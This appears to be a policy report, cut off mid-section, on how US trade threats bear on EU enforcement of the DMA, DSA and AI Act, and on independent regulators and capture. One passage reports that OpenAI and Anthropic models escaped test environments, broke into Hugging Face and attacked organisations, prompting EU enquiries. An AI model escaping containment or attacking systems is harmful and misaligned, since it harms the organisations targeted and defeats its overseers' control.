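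The legal test for retaliating under Section 301 is fairly easy to meet. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) states that a practice can be "unreasonable" without breaking any international agreement, and that the government does not have to show the "serious" or "material" injury that other US trade laws require. The paper was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund. The US government also judges its own complaint, since the process relies on it demonstrating internally what it considers unfair, according to the German broadcaster DW.

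The penalties can fall on companies outside the dispute. ITIF's paper ends with a list of luxury goods and vehicles. In December 2025 the Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European services and named companies that had enjoyed free access to the American market. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists DHL, SAP and Mistral AI among them. Mistral is France's leading AI developer, so a European AI company could be penalized for the way the EU treats its American competitors.

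The threat of tariffs has sometimes been enough to produce a deal. In 2019 the first Trump administration opened a Section 301 investigation of France's tax on digital services, and it later investigated other countries and the EU as a whole. Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025) says the dispute with European countries ended in a deal that avoided tariffs. The US Trade Representative closed the EU-wide case in March 2021, according to its list of documents in those cases.

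Section 301 became more important in 2026, after the Supreme Court struck down Trump's biggest tariffs. The administration needed another legal basis, and in July it used Section 301 to tax imports from more than 60 trading partners, including the EU, for failing to keep out goods made with forced labour.

### Tariff relief, visas and access to models

The administration can also refuse to lower an existing tariff. The EU and the United States agreed in July 2025 to cap American tariffs on most European goods at 15%, but American duties on steel stayed at 50%. That November the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told EU ministers in Brussels that relief for steel depended on changes to Europe's digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this blackmail. Such a refusal requires no investigation, hearing or deadline, and the administration can deny that it has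 punished anyone.

Visa restrictions affect officials and experts personally. In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, who had overseen the Digital Services Act (DSA) as a commissioner. The other four worked for organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Breton had left the Commission more than a year earlier, so serving officials could see that they might be punished for a decision even after leaving office. The same threat might work better on the AI Act's scientific panel, because many of its academic members probably need to attend American conferences and work with American laboratories.

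The US government can also restrict access to American technology. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on advanced chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which made it easier to imagine Europe losing access to a leading American model. Europe would have few quick substitutes, since ITIF reports that it relies on American technology for about 90% of its cloud infrastructure. But if the US cut off European customers, the American developer would lose a large market. A tariff on European cars is a more convenient threat because it does not hurt the company that the administration is trying to protect.

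### Four days in September 2025

Google runs tools that advertisers use to buy space on websites, tools that publishers use to sell it, and an exchange that connects the two. The Commission began investigating this business in 2021 because it suspected a conflict of interest. By the end of August 2025 Ribera was ready to fine the company under EU competition law.

The timing was awkward for the EU's trade negotiators. The United States had promised in the July deal to cut its tariff on European cars from 27.5% to 15% but had not yet done so, and Trump had just threatened to retaliate against European rules for technology companies.

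*Google's adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions* (Crofts, Vasant and Hirst, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what followed. On Friday 29 August the Commission told Google to expect the decision on Monday. Over the weekend Gail Slater, the head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, emailed an official in Brussels to suggest a delay. Ribera's staff refused. On Monday morning, hours before the planned announcement, Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, moved to suspend the decision. Crofts and colleagues called this highly irregular.

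Three people told Reuters the next day that Šefčovič had caused the delay by asking questions about the decision. Reuters, in a report that Insurance Journal carried, linked the delay to the promised cut in car tariffs, and one source expected the delay to last no more than a month. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, publicly protested that the delay set an alarming precedent for independent enforcement.

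On Friday 5 September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion. Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation the same day, The Hill reported. But the administration still put the cut in car tariffs into effect later that month and backdated it to 1 August.

Fear of retaliation very likely caused the delay. The Commission had set a date, told the company and then missed the date, and several people gave that fear as the reason. But the Commission did not wait until the car tariff was safe, so the fear was not strong enough to decide the outcome. Publicity may have helped, because news of the delay came out on the first day and any further delay would have looked like surrender.

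The motive of Slater, the American official, is less clear. The Justice Department was also suing Google over the same business. It had won a ruling in April that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the market, and it was about to ask a judge to make Google sell its advertising exchange. According to Crofts and colleagues, Slater also said that the Google cases should be kept separate from the trade talks. Slater may have wanted to coordinate the two cases rather than protect Google. Šefčovič's concern about cars does not depend on Slater's motive, because the president had made the threat in public.

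### Larger threats after each fine

In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, charging X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million for misleading users with its blue "verified" badges, running an inadequate public database of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. Five days later Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, complained that the July trade deal contained "language about no discrimination against US digital actors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). The published joint statement commits both sides to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but it does not name the DSA or the DMA, and the Commission has always said it did not bargain over either law.

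On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million in two decisions under the DMA (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). It fined Google €460 million for placing its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results above those of competitors, and €430 million for keeping app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers outside its app store.

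Greer replied the same day that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). In other words, the EU should stop enforcing the law while the two sides discussed it. The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

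| Date | Commission's decision | American response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Fines Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million (DMA) | The White House calls the fines extortion |
| September 2025 | Fines Google €2.95 billion (competition law) | Trump threatens a Section 301 investigation |
| December 2025 | Fines X €120 million (DSA) | The Trade Representative's office threatens European service companies; the State Department bars five Europeans |
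| July 2026 | Fines Google €890 million (DMA) | Trump announces a Section 301 investigation |

By October 2026 the administration was again withholding tariff relief. In a post on 22 October, the digital rights campaigner Penfrat (2026) quoted a Politico report that the United States had renewed its warning that it would not lower tariffs on steel and a range of other European goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA. Politico's two sources said the Commission had passed this message to EU governments the week before. The Commission declined to comment.

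### Did the United States open the investigation?

American pressure does not appear to have changed European digital enforcement. The Trade Representative has to publish a notice to start a Section 301 case, so a president's post on social media is not enough. The Trade Representative does not appear to have published such a notice about European technology rules by early December 2026.

Trump's July post about the EU had none of the procedural details that the administration gave when it opened cases on Brazil and Germany. In July 2025 the Trade Representative's office announced an investigation of Brazil and listed the practices it would examine, including digital trade (USTR 2025). When it opened a case in 2026 about the prices Germany pays for medicines, the office said it had requested consultations and gave a deadline for comments and a hearing date.

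Trump had already threatened a Section 301 case in September 2025, and in December a person familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the government was preparing one. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 21 July 2026, two days before the Google fine, that members of Congress were asking for an investigation of the DMA and the DSA. ITIF (2026) counted 25 House members behind the letter requesting it and welcomed Trump's announcement as if the case had already begun.

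The administration may gain by not opening a formal investigation. An investigation would give the EU a list of complaints to answer, and American importers could use the hearing to object to higher prices. It would also have to end in a decision. Imposing tariffs would leave the administration with less to threaten, and its next threat would be less convincing if it decided against them.

A separate Section 301 case makes this easy to misread. In March 2026 the Trade Representative opened an investigation of China, the EU and other economies over excess manufacturing capacity. The industries involved include steel, cars, batteries and ships, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Starts Trade Probe Into China, EU as Trump Revives Duties*. In November the United States published its findings against the EU. The Commission rejected them and told Washington to respect the 15% ceiling, according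 to Gaveas's *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* (2026). Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026) reported that by 1 December Trump was threatening new tariffs on European goods.

The capacity case concerns factories and began four months before Google was fined in July, so none of this was a penalty for the fine. But the administration could offer to lift the tariffs resulting from the case in return for concessions on digital rules, as it has reportedly done with steel tariffs.

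### What can be observed, and what cannot

Timing is the easiest effect to see, but only when somebody leaks the planned date, because a long case may otherwise just be a difficult one. The Commission opened DMA investigations of Apple, Meta and Google on the same day in March 2024. It fined Apple and Meta after about 13 months, close to the law's 12-month goal, but took 28 months to fine Google. Pressure could explain the gap, since the EU had more to lose once it had a trade deal to protect. Google's negotiations with the Commission over changes to its search results, which officials said had made substantial progress, could also explain it.

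The size of a fine does not show what the Commission would have chosen without the threats. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, which for Google's parent company is more than €30 billion. Each of the July 2026 fines was less than 2% of that maximum. That looks lenient, but the Commission has never set a DMA fine without an American threat in the background, so there is no baseline for comparison. The White House put the law under review in February 2025, two months before the first DMA fines.

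Competition law provides a longer record. The Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017, €4.3 billion in 2018 and €1.5 billion in 2019. The €2.95 billion fine of 2025 is within that range. Reuters had reported a week before the planned date that the fine would be modest. Either its sources were wrong, they were comparing the fine with the record one of 2018, or the amount was later raised. The size of the fine gives little reason to think that American pressure reduced it.

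Whether X's fine of €120 million (about $140 million) looks like a retreat depends on what it is compared with. The DSA caps fines at 6% of turnover, and outside estimates put X's own revenue at roughly $3 billion a year. If officials counted only that revenue, the maximum was about $180 million and the fine was severe. The fine looks like a retreat when compared with an April 2025 New York Times report that the penalty could exceed $1 billion. A penalty that large would have required officials to count revenue from Musk's other companies. The decision also left out the most serious part of the case, on illegal content and disinformation.

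Remedies matter more to Google than fines it can easily afford. In 2023 the Commission said that Google would probably have to sell part of its advertising business, but in September 2025 it gave Google 60 days to propose its own solution. This may have been a concession to the US government, although that government was itself asking an American court to force a sale at the time. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to change its search results and app store terms within 60 days or risk daily penalties. Foo reported in *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine* that further fines were unlikely because Google was already making changes. The Commission had also recently taken two other measures, on Android and Google's search service, that Greer described as forced technology transfer. If the Commission had been trying to placate Washington, it would probably have dropped those measures first.

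The EU has made one visible concession, a small one. The Commission had long insisted that its digital laws were not up for negotiation, but Greer said in April 2026 that the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever", according to ITIF's paper. The talks may change nothing, but they give American officials a regular opportunity to object before a decision.

American pressure has not stopped the Commission from starting investigations of American companies. It began investigating Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services two months after Trump's threat over the advertising fine. In January 2026, a month after the visa bans, it opened a new case against X over sexualised images from its chatbot, Grok. But the Commission might have opened more cases without the pressure. A cautious regulator would probably yield first by leaving some cases unopened, which outsiders cannot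 observe.

To detect the missing cases, a researcher would need the Commission's internal list of complaints. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the threats the Commission opened cases on 60% of serious complaints, both for American companies and for others. If it later opened cases on only 30% of those about American companies but still 60% of those about others, that would be good evidence of influence, provided that the complaints were equally strong in both periods. Comparing only American cases before and after would not be enough, because the Commission might have become more lenient with everyone, for instance out of concern for Europe's economic growth.

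Even this comparison could miss part of the effect, because companies that expect the Commission to do nothing may stop complaining, which would shorten the list. There are also few cases. Only two of the seven DMA gatekeepers, ByteDance and Booking, are not American, so one unusual decision about either could reverse the result.

European officials deny that pressure affects them. When asked about American objections in July 2026, Ribera said that "our duty and obligation is to comply with the laws". Officials would say this whether or not it was true, so the denials are weak evidence. The fines are better evidence, because the Commission issued them when it had good reason to expect retaliation.

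### Do the rules discriminate against American companies?

ITIF points out that five of the seven gatekeepers are American and that American firms provide nearly all of the designated services. The DMA restricts these companies without requiring proof that they dominate a market, and they cannot defend a banned practice by showing that it benefits consumers. Greer adds that Google's fines exceed 2% of the EU's budget. On this view, the EU is taxing its most successful foreign competitors and handing their data to rivals.

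The European answer is that the thresholds measure size and do not mention nationality. The law also covers a Chinese company and a Dutch one, and the Commission has spared several American services. Fines go into the EU budget and reduce what member governments pay in, so the Commission does not get more to spend.

The count of gatekeepers does not show whether the designations were biased, because the largest technology companies are mostly American. ITIF itself quotes a European report finding that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies are European. A random selection of seven gatekeepers from those 50 would include about 0.6 European companies on average, and the actual number is one. This is a rough check, since not all 50 run online platforms, but it suggests that a neutral rule would produce about as many European gatekeepers.

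A stronger American argument is that lawmakers chose the thresholds with particular companies in mind. In 2021 Andreas Schwab, who led the European Parliament's work on the DMA, told the Financial Times that the law should concentrate on the five biggest American companies, and that it should not include a European one just to please President Biden. Lawmakers can write a rule that never mentions nationality and still know which companies it will cover. But regulators had been investigating the same five companies for a decade, so a focus on them might reflect their conduct as much as their nationality.

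The argument would also apply to AI. ITIF reports that US institutions produced 40 notable AI models in 2024 and Chinese institutions produced 15, so even a neutral designation power would mostly affect American developers. With a compute threshold, the Commission can at least reply that the same number applies to everyone. If it used its judgment to designate the American model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, it would have to explain why it had not designated a similar model from Mistral or DeepSeek.

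### Has the pressure reached the AI Act?

The threats described above name the DMA, the DSA or fines on particular companies, but not the AI Act. The US government has objected to the Act through diplomatic channels. In April 2025 its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose models, but did not publicly threaten tariffs. There is therefore no clear public evidence that Washington has tied enforcement of the AI Act to trade. But Greer's July statement complained about the DMA "and other actions", and Trump objects to European fines on American companies in general, so both could easily extend their complaints to the AI Act.

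In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews's reporting. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, announced the requests at a summit in Dublin in October.

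On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The maximum fine under the AI Act would be large enough to draw the president's attention.

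If the investigations slip to January or later, some people will blame the White House, but there is also a legal reason for caution. The AI Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating them as failures to assess risk during internal research. A careful regulator would want to settle whether the Act applies before opening a case against two of the world's most valuable start-ups or newly listed companies. Delay alone is a weaker sign of pressure than what happened in the advertising case, where the Commission abandoned a fixed date at the last minute after the trade commissioner objected.

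These cases would be harder for the US government to call discriminatory than the DMA fines, because Hugging Face is an American company and the two developers reported the incidents themselves. But that may not restrain the president, who objected to the advertising fine while his Justice Department was suing Google over the same conduct.

Neither case involves discretionary designation. The leading models of both companies are almost certainly above the compute threshold, so the enquiries concern whether the companies carried out duties they already have. The Commission has also announced these enquiries, so journalists will notice if it drops them, but they might not notice if it quietly ignored a model below the threshold.

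## Would an independent authority withstand trade threats better?

In theory, an independent authority would withstand trade threats better, provided that ministers cannot quickly overrule it and the threatening government knows this. These conditions are hard to meet, and no regulator that has faced American pressure has clearly met both.

### How a tariff reaches a regulator

A foreign government cannot dismiss European officials or cut their budget. Apart from visa bans, it can mostly put pressure on them only by hurting people who had no part in the decision. A tariff on cars hurts a Slovak carworker just as much whether a commissioner, a minister or a panel of professors signed the designation, and protecting whoever signed it from dismissal does not reduce that harm.

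But the tariff still has to change somebody's mind, and an official with a secure job and no responsibility for trade has little personal reason to fear it. Usually the carmakers complain to ministers, who then pressure the official. Legal independence can block that pressure. This independence was missing in the Google advertising case, where the trade commissioner could suspend the fine.

### Why tied hands can help

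The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that negotiators can gain by giving up their freedom to make concessions. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller will not believe a simple refusal to pay more, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows this must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

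Governments can be in the same position. If ministers are free to make any deal, their partners expect them to give way eventually, but a refusal is believable if a law fixes the ministers' position and the legislature will not meet in time to change it. Schelling also mentions bank vaults with time locks, which make it pointless to threaten the manager, and a Yale rule that stopped instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it. An independent designation authority would let the EU's trade commissioner say truthfully that somebody else makes the decision.

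The buyer's trick can fail, because the seller can pay the third party to cancel the bet. For a designation authority, the third party is whoever can overrule it or change the law it operates under. The other side can also argue that the commitment is less binding than it looks. For instance, American negotiators could fairly point out that the AI Act does not oblige the Commission to designate any model below the compute threshold. If both sides have committed themselves irrevocably, Europe designates the model, the United States imposes the tariffs, and both are worse off.

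Later theorists have treated commitment as a matter of degree. In Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, neither side can be sure that a commitment will hold. As commitments weaken, the outcome approaches that of bargaining without them. An authority that ministers could probably overrule would therefore add little to Europe's bargaining strength.

### Bargaining at home and abroad

The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with foreigners and with their own public at the same time. He called the set of deals that a negotiator could get approved at home the "win-set". A small win-set helps a negotiator hold out for better terms but makes a deal less likely. When the United States negotiated the Panama Canal treaty, its secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have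 to accept the result.

Suppose the EU and the United States are bargaining over how fully Europe will enforce its AI rules, on a scale from 0 to 100. The United States would accept anything up to 60, and the EU could get anything from 20 upwards approved at home. If an independent authority ruled out any deal below 50, only deals between 50 and 60 would remain, and Europe would prefer those to most of the others. If the authority ruled out any below 70, there would be no deal.

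But Putnam also gives a reason to doubt that independence helps. Insulating central banks from domestic politics enlarges the win-set, because central bankers can then agree to things that voters would reject. A larger win-set makes agreement easier, but it also makes the negotiator easier to pressure into concessions. A dictator's diplomats have the same weakness, since they cannot plausibly blame public opinion for a refusal.

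An independent authority is compatible with Schelling's argument if its officials stay out of trade negotiations. Commissioners are free to make concessions because they do not face elections, and they have the opportunity because they negotiate trade deals themselves. A separate authority with no role in trade talks would reduce what commissioners could offer. An agency head who privately discussed the timing of cases with American officials would undo that advantage.

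### What the other side has to believe

Carrying out a tariff threat is usually costly for the United States because American buyers pay more for the taxed goods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping a designation is worth 8 to the US government and that imposing the tariffs, which it does only if the threat fails, costs it 5. If the threat works with probability p, the government gains on average when 8p is greater than 5(1 − p), or when p is above about 38%. It would gain 2.8 on average by threatening a political decision-maker who gives way 60% of the time, but lose 3.7 on average by threatening an independent authority that gives way 10% of the time.

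The US government has to believe the 10% figure, however. Putnam found that negotiators at the 1978 Bonn summit were usually wrong about politics in each other's countries. The US president can now dismiss the heads of most agencies, so American officials may assume that European leaders have similar influence over their agencies. A public power to overrule the authority would strengthen that assumption.

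The threat may also be aimed at the law instead of a particular designation. Suppose the authority never gives way, but tariffs have a 25% chance of persuading EU lawmakers to abolish the designation power, which would be worth 30 to the United States. The average gain of 7.5 exceeds the tariffs' cost of 5, so they are worth imposing even though the designation stands. Amending the AI Act takes time because it requires a Commission proposal and the support of both the European Parliament and the member governments, but tariffs can stay in place for years. Putnam advises retaliating governments to target undecided people. In the EU, those might be the few governments whose votes would decide the amendment.

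A president who wants the tariffs anyway, for revenue or to protect American factories, may see no downside to imposing them. Removing Europe's ability to concede would not deter such a president.

### Canada gave way twice

In June 2024 Canada introduced a 3% tax on revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due. On 29 June the Canadian government said it would withdraw the tax, and the two countries agreed to resume talks and aim for a deal by 21 July, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025).

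Canada's digital services tax was an act of parliament, but ministers were still able to announce that they would stop collecting it before parliament had repealed it. Parliament did so nine months later in the Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026), and backdated the repeal to the day the tax had become law. Bloomberg Tax's *Canada Set to Complete Refunds of Defunct Digital Services Tax* (2026) reported that the tax agency refunded the roughly C$647 million that companies had paid before the repeal.

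Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, had more formal independence. In May 2026 it decided that large streaming services such as Netflix must contribute 15% of their Canadian revenue to Canadian content, triple the previous share. The American film industry's trade association asked the Canadian cabinet to reconsider, and the US ambassador called for an end to the policy. In early June the government told the regulator to back down and promised the sector C$600 million of public money instead, according to AP's *Canadian government tells regulator to back off* (2026).

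Global News' *Ottawa orders CRTC review of streamer spending rules, citing consumer cost* reported that the government did this with a policy direction, a general instruction on how to apply the law. Prime Minister Mark Carney cited the cost to consumers, and the culture minister said that American objections were not the only reason. Even if those explanations are true, the episode shows that an independent regulator adds little protection when ministers can give it directions, because the industry could go to the cabinet instead of persuading the CRTC.

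Canada gained little visible benefit from the concessions. Talks froze again in October 2025, after Trump objected to an Ontario advertisement that quoted Ronald Reagan criticising tariffs. In July 2026 Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that Canada would get no credit "for doing something bad and then undoing it", according to The Canadian Press' *Canada’s concessions have meant little to Trump administration* (2026).

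In August, U.S.-Canada trade talks collapsed four days after Trump had said a deal was in place (Berkowitz and Brown, *U.S.-Canada trade talks collapse, massive tariffs to take effect*, 2026). The United States put 50% tariffs on about US$20 billion of Canadian goods, just over 5% of Canada's exports to the United States (The Straits Times, *US-Canada trade talks collapse, triggering 50% Trump tariffs*, 2026). Days later, the CRTC said it would go ahead with writing rules on Canadian content, which had contributed to the collapse, according to The Canadian Press (*CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules*, 2026).

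This weakens the case for giving way. In the earlier example, a government spared a company because doing so was certain to prevent tariffs costing 15. If sparing the company only reduced the chance of tariffs from 80% to 60%, it would save 3 on average. Designation would bring 12, so the government would do better to designate.

Canada might have suffered more if it had refused to withdraw its digital services tax. Its trade agreement with the United States and Mexico continued to shield it from many other tariffs. But the withdrawal did not end the threats against such taxes. A year later, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

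### Britain designated Google and Apple

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a designation power much like the one in the AI Act. Under a 2024 law, it can give a technology company "strategic market status" in a particular activity. The company's turnover must exceed a threshold, but the CMA must also judge whether the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. Designation lets the CMA impose rules on the company's conduct.

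Ministers put pressure on the CMA while it was considering its first cases. In January 2025 they replaced its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. In May they issued a "strategic steer" that told the CMA to support economic growth. The CMA still designated Google for search in October 2025, and later that month it designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms.

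The CMA's designations are some evidence that a regulator can act on its own judgment while ministers are asking it to be gentler. They are much weaker evidence about trade threats, because the US government does not appear to have publicly tied tariffs to them. The CMA could also easily soften their effect, since designation brings few duties until the CMA writes the conduct rules. In February 2026 it proposed to accept commitments from Apple and Google on how they run their app stores instead of imposing binding requirements.

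| Decision | Who made it | What politicians did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's digital services tax | Government and parliament | Withdrew it two days after talks broke off | Tax abolished |
| Canada's streaming contributions | A regulator that ministers can direct | Told it to reconsider | Increase put on hold; rule-making went ahead after talks collapsed |
| EU fine on Google's advertising business | The Commission | The trade commissioner suspended it | Fine issued four days late |
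| UK designations of Google and Apple | A regulator whose chair ministers appoint | Replaced the chair and issued a steer | Designations went ahead |

In these cases, the more independent decision-makers did not consistently withstand trade threats better. The Commission is the most political decision-maker in the table apart from Canada's government, yet it fined Google almost on time. British ministers had full control over the UK's digital services tax and kept it when they reached a trade deal with Trump in May 2025.

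Economic exposure may explain more than independence does. Canada sends most of its exports to the United States, while the EU is a much larger economy with more ways to respond. The measures also differed, since a tax takes money from companies immediately and a British designation does not.

The two Canadian cases are easier to compare because they also involved the same American administration. In both, ministers could undo the measure quickly, and they did. This supports Schelling's condition that the government must be unable to intervene. None of the cases shows what happens when that condition holds, because politicians had some way to influence the decision in every one.

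### Raising the cost of the threat

An independent authority makes a threat less likely to work. The EU can also try to make threats more damaging to the country that issues them, using the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign country uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. A threat to impose tariffs unless the Commission cancelled a designation would fit this description well. A quiet refusal to lower existing steel tariffs would be harder to classify.

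The Commission examines the case, normally within four months. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, which represents the member governments, to confirm the finding by a qualified majority. This requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission must then try to negotiate a settlement with the foreign government. If talks fail, it can propose countermeasures, including tariffs, limits on trade in services and on investment, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on intellectual property rights. A qualified majority of member governments can block the proposal.

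The EU does not appear to have used the instrument as of early December 2026. President Macron of France called for its use in January, when Trump threatened several European countries with tariffs over Greenland, but Trump dropped the threat within days. Zurstrassen and Schaupp argue in *Europe needs new trade tools* (2026) that the obstacle is a lack of political will, because the instrument already gives the EU what it needs to counter coercion.

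*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper by Schaupp for the European trade policy think tank GTPO, examined 27 episodes of coercion against member states since 2016. The countries directly targeted or especially exposed never made up the majority that the Council needs. The broadest case involved seven countries, and twelve member states did not appear in the data. Unaffected governments have little reason to risk retaliation on behalf of the others.

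This obstacle might be smaller after an AI designation, because the United States could put tariffs on the whole EU. But a tariff on cars would hurt some countries far more than others. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, would also have its own reasons to avoid a trade dispute.

In the earlier numerical example, imposing tariffs cost the United States 5. If European countermeasures raised that to 13, the United States would lose 0.4 on average by threatening even the political decision-maker who gives way 60% of the time, so the EU could deter the threat without an independent authority. But the United States would have to expect the countermeasures, and these have the same time-inconsistency problem as designation. Countermeasures also raise prices in Europe, so once the American tariffs are in place, governments may decide not to impose them.

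GTPO proposes that published indicators should oblige the Commission to open an examination, and that the Commission instead of the Council should make the formal finding of coercion. Governments would keep control over countermeasures. The change would remove a Council vote that can fail before anyone has lost anything. But it would also give the finding to the same college of commissioners that might have held up the designation for fear of a trade dispute.

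The paper also argues that the EU should share the costs of retaliation among its members. The Commission has promised to present a solidarity mechanism for this in December 2026. Schelling similarly argued that people are harder to threaten when they have visibly shared a risk in advance, as they do with insurance. If car workers knew that the EU would compensate them, their government would have less reason to ask for a designation to be dropped.

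An independent authority could not impose countermeasures or pay compensation itself. It would rely on politicians for both, and they might be slow to defend a designation they had opposed.

### Designating together

The United States gains less by retaliating against one country if other countries have designated the same model. Suppose the duties cost a developer 10 units in the first jurisdiction, mostly for testing and security, and 1 in each additional jurisdiction that accepts the same work. If five jurisdictions designate the model, the developer pays 14. Persuading one of them to withdraw saves the developer only 1. To save it all 14, the United States would have to persuade all five. If each had a 60% chance of giving way, independently of the others, the chance that all five would do so is only about 8%. Schelling suggested the same defence for the house buyer, who could bet with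 so many people that the seller could not afford to negotiate with them all.

*U.S. won't drop digital issues in trade talks* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Steve Verheul, Canada's former chief trade negotiator, has argued that Canada would be stronger on digital issues if it worked with allies that have similar interests. Verheul also said that it is hard to design non-discriminatory policies because so many of the largest digital companies are American. A joint designation would still face the complaint that it discriminates against American companies, and the American government might describe it as several countries ganging up on them.

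Joint designation is not yet legally possible, since no other jurisdiction appears to have a power like the Commission's, but shared evaluations would be easier. Government AI institutes from several countries, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, have run joint tests with the EU since 2024. If such a group found that the American model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations matched the most advanced ones, the Commission could cite a result it had not produced alone. American participation would make the result especially hard to dismiss as European protectionism, but would also let the US government delay the tests or withdraw from them.

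The Financial Stability Board's list of globally systemic banks is something close to joint designation. Many of the Board's member countries have banks on the list, so each accepts a burden on its own banks in return for the same burden on their competitors. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so under a similar arrangement for AI, the United States would give up much more than countries with no leading developer.

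A coalition also depends on its members refusing separate deals. The United States could offer one country lower tariffs in exchange for dropping out, and each country would be tempted to let the others take the risk. Once one left, the others would face more pressure with fewer allies. Members would therefore give way one after another rather than independently, so the 8% figure is too optimistic.

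If five authorities share evaluations and rely on one flawed test, they will all make the same mistake. They would also need agreements on handling developers' confidential information, and some of their laws might not allow such agreements. If each authority waited for the others, the model could be out of date before any of them designated it.

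## Has lobbying weakened the power to designate AI models?

Companies lobbied hard over the AI Act, and its heaviest duties now fall on fewer models than the European Parliament wanted in 2023. But lobbying did not remove the Commission's power to designate a model by judgment, which negotiators created in the same compromise that narrowed the duties. The narrowing alone does not establish regulatory capture, since a company can get a change it asked for without harming the public.

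### What counts as capture?

Lobbying is an attempt to change an official decision, and influence means the attempt worked. Capture also requires a lasting shift away from the public interest. Suppose a developer shows the AI Office that a popular benchmark is faulty, and the office stops using it. The developer has lobbied and had influence, but this is not capture because the public gains from better tests.

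In his classic paper *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry will often prefer a barrier against newcomers over a cash subsidy, which newcomers would share. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the 48 states, Stigler found looser weight limits where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

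This pattern fits the railways' interests, but that does not prove they caused it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that researchers following Stigler often infer a rule's purpose from its effects, although almost any rule benefits somebody. Under their stricter test, anyone alleging capture must give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, and must show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the group's. They must also show that the group intentionally caused the shift and that its actions explain an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss think American airline regulation comes closest to passing, since the regulator had admitted no new major airline for decades, but even there they find the proof of industry action incomplete.

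Regulatory capture can also weaken rules, an effect Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Capture comes in degrees, and a weakly captured regulator may still be better than no regulator.

The first part of the test is the hardest to apply to AI, because people disagree about what the rules are for. In a ProMarket essay, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by the laws a legislature has passed. This works for events after the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but not for the negotiations before it, when lawmakers were arguing about what the public interest was.

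### How much do companies lobby, and how?

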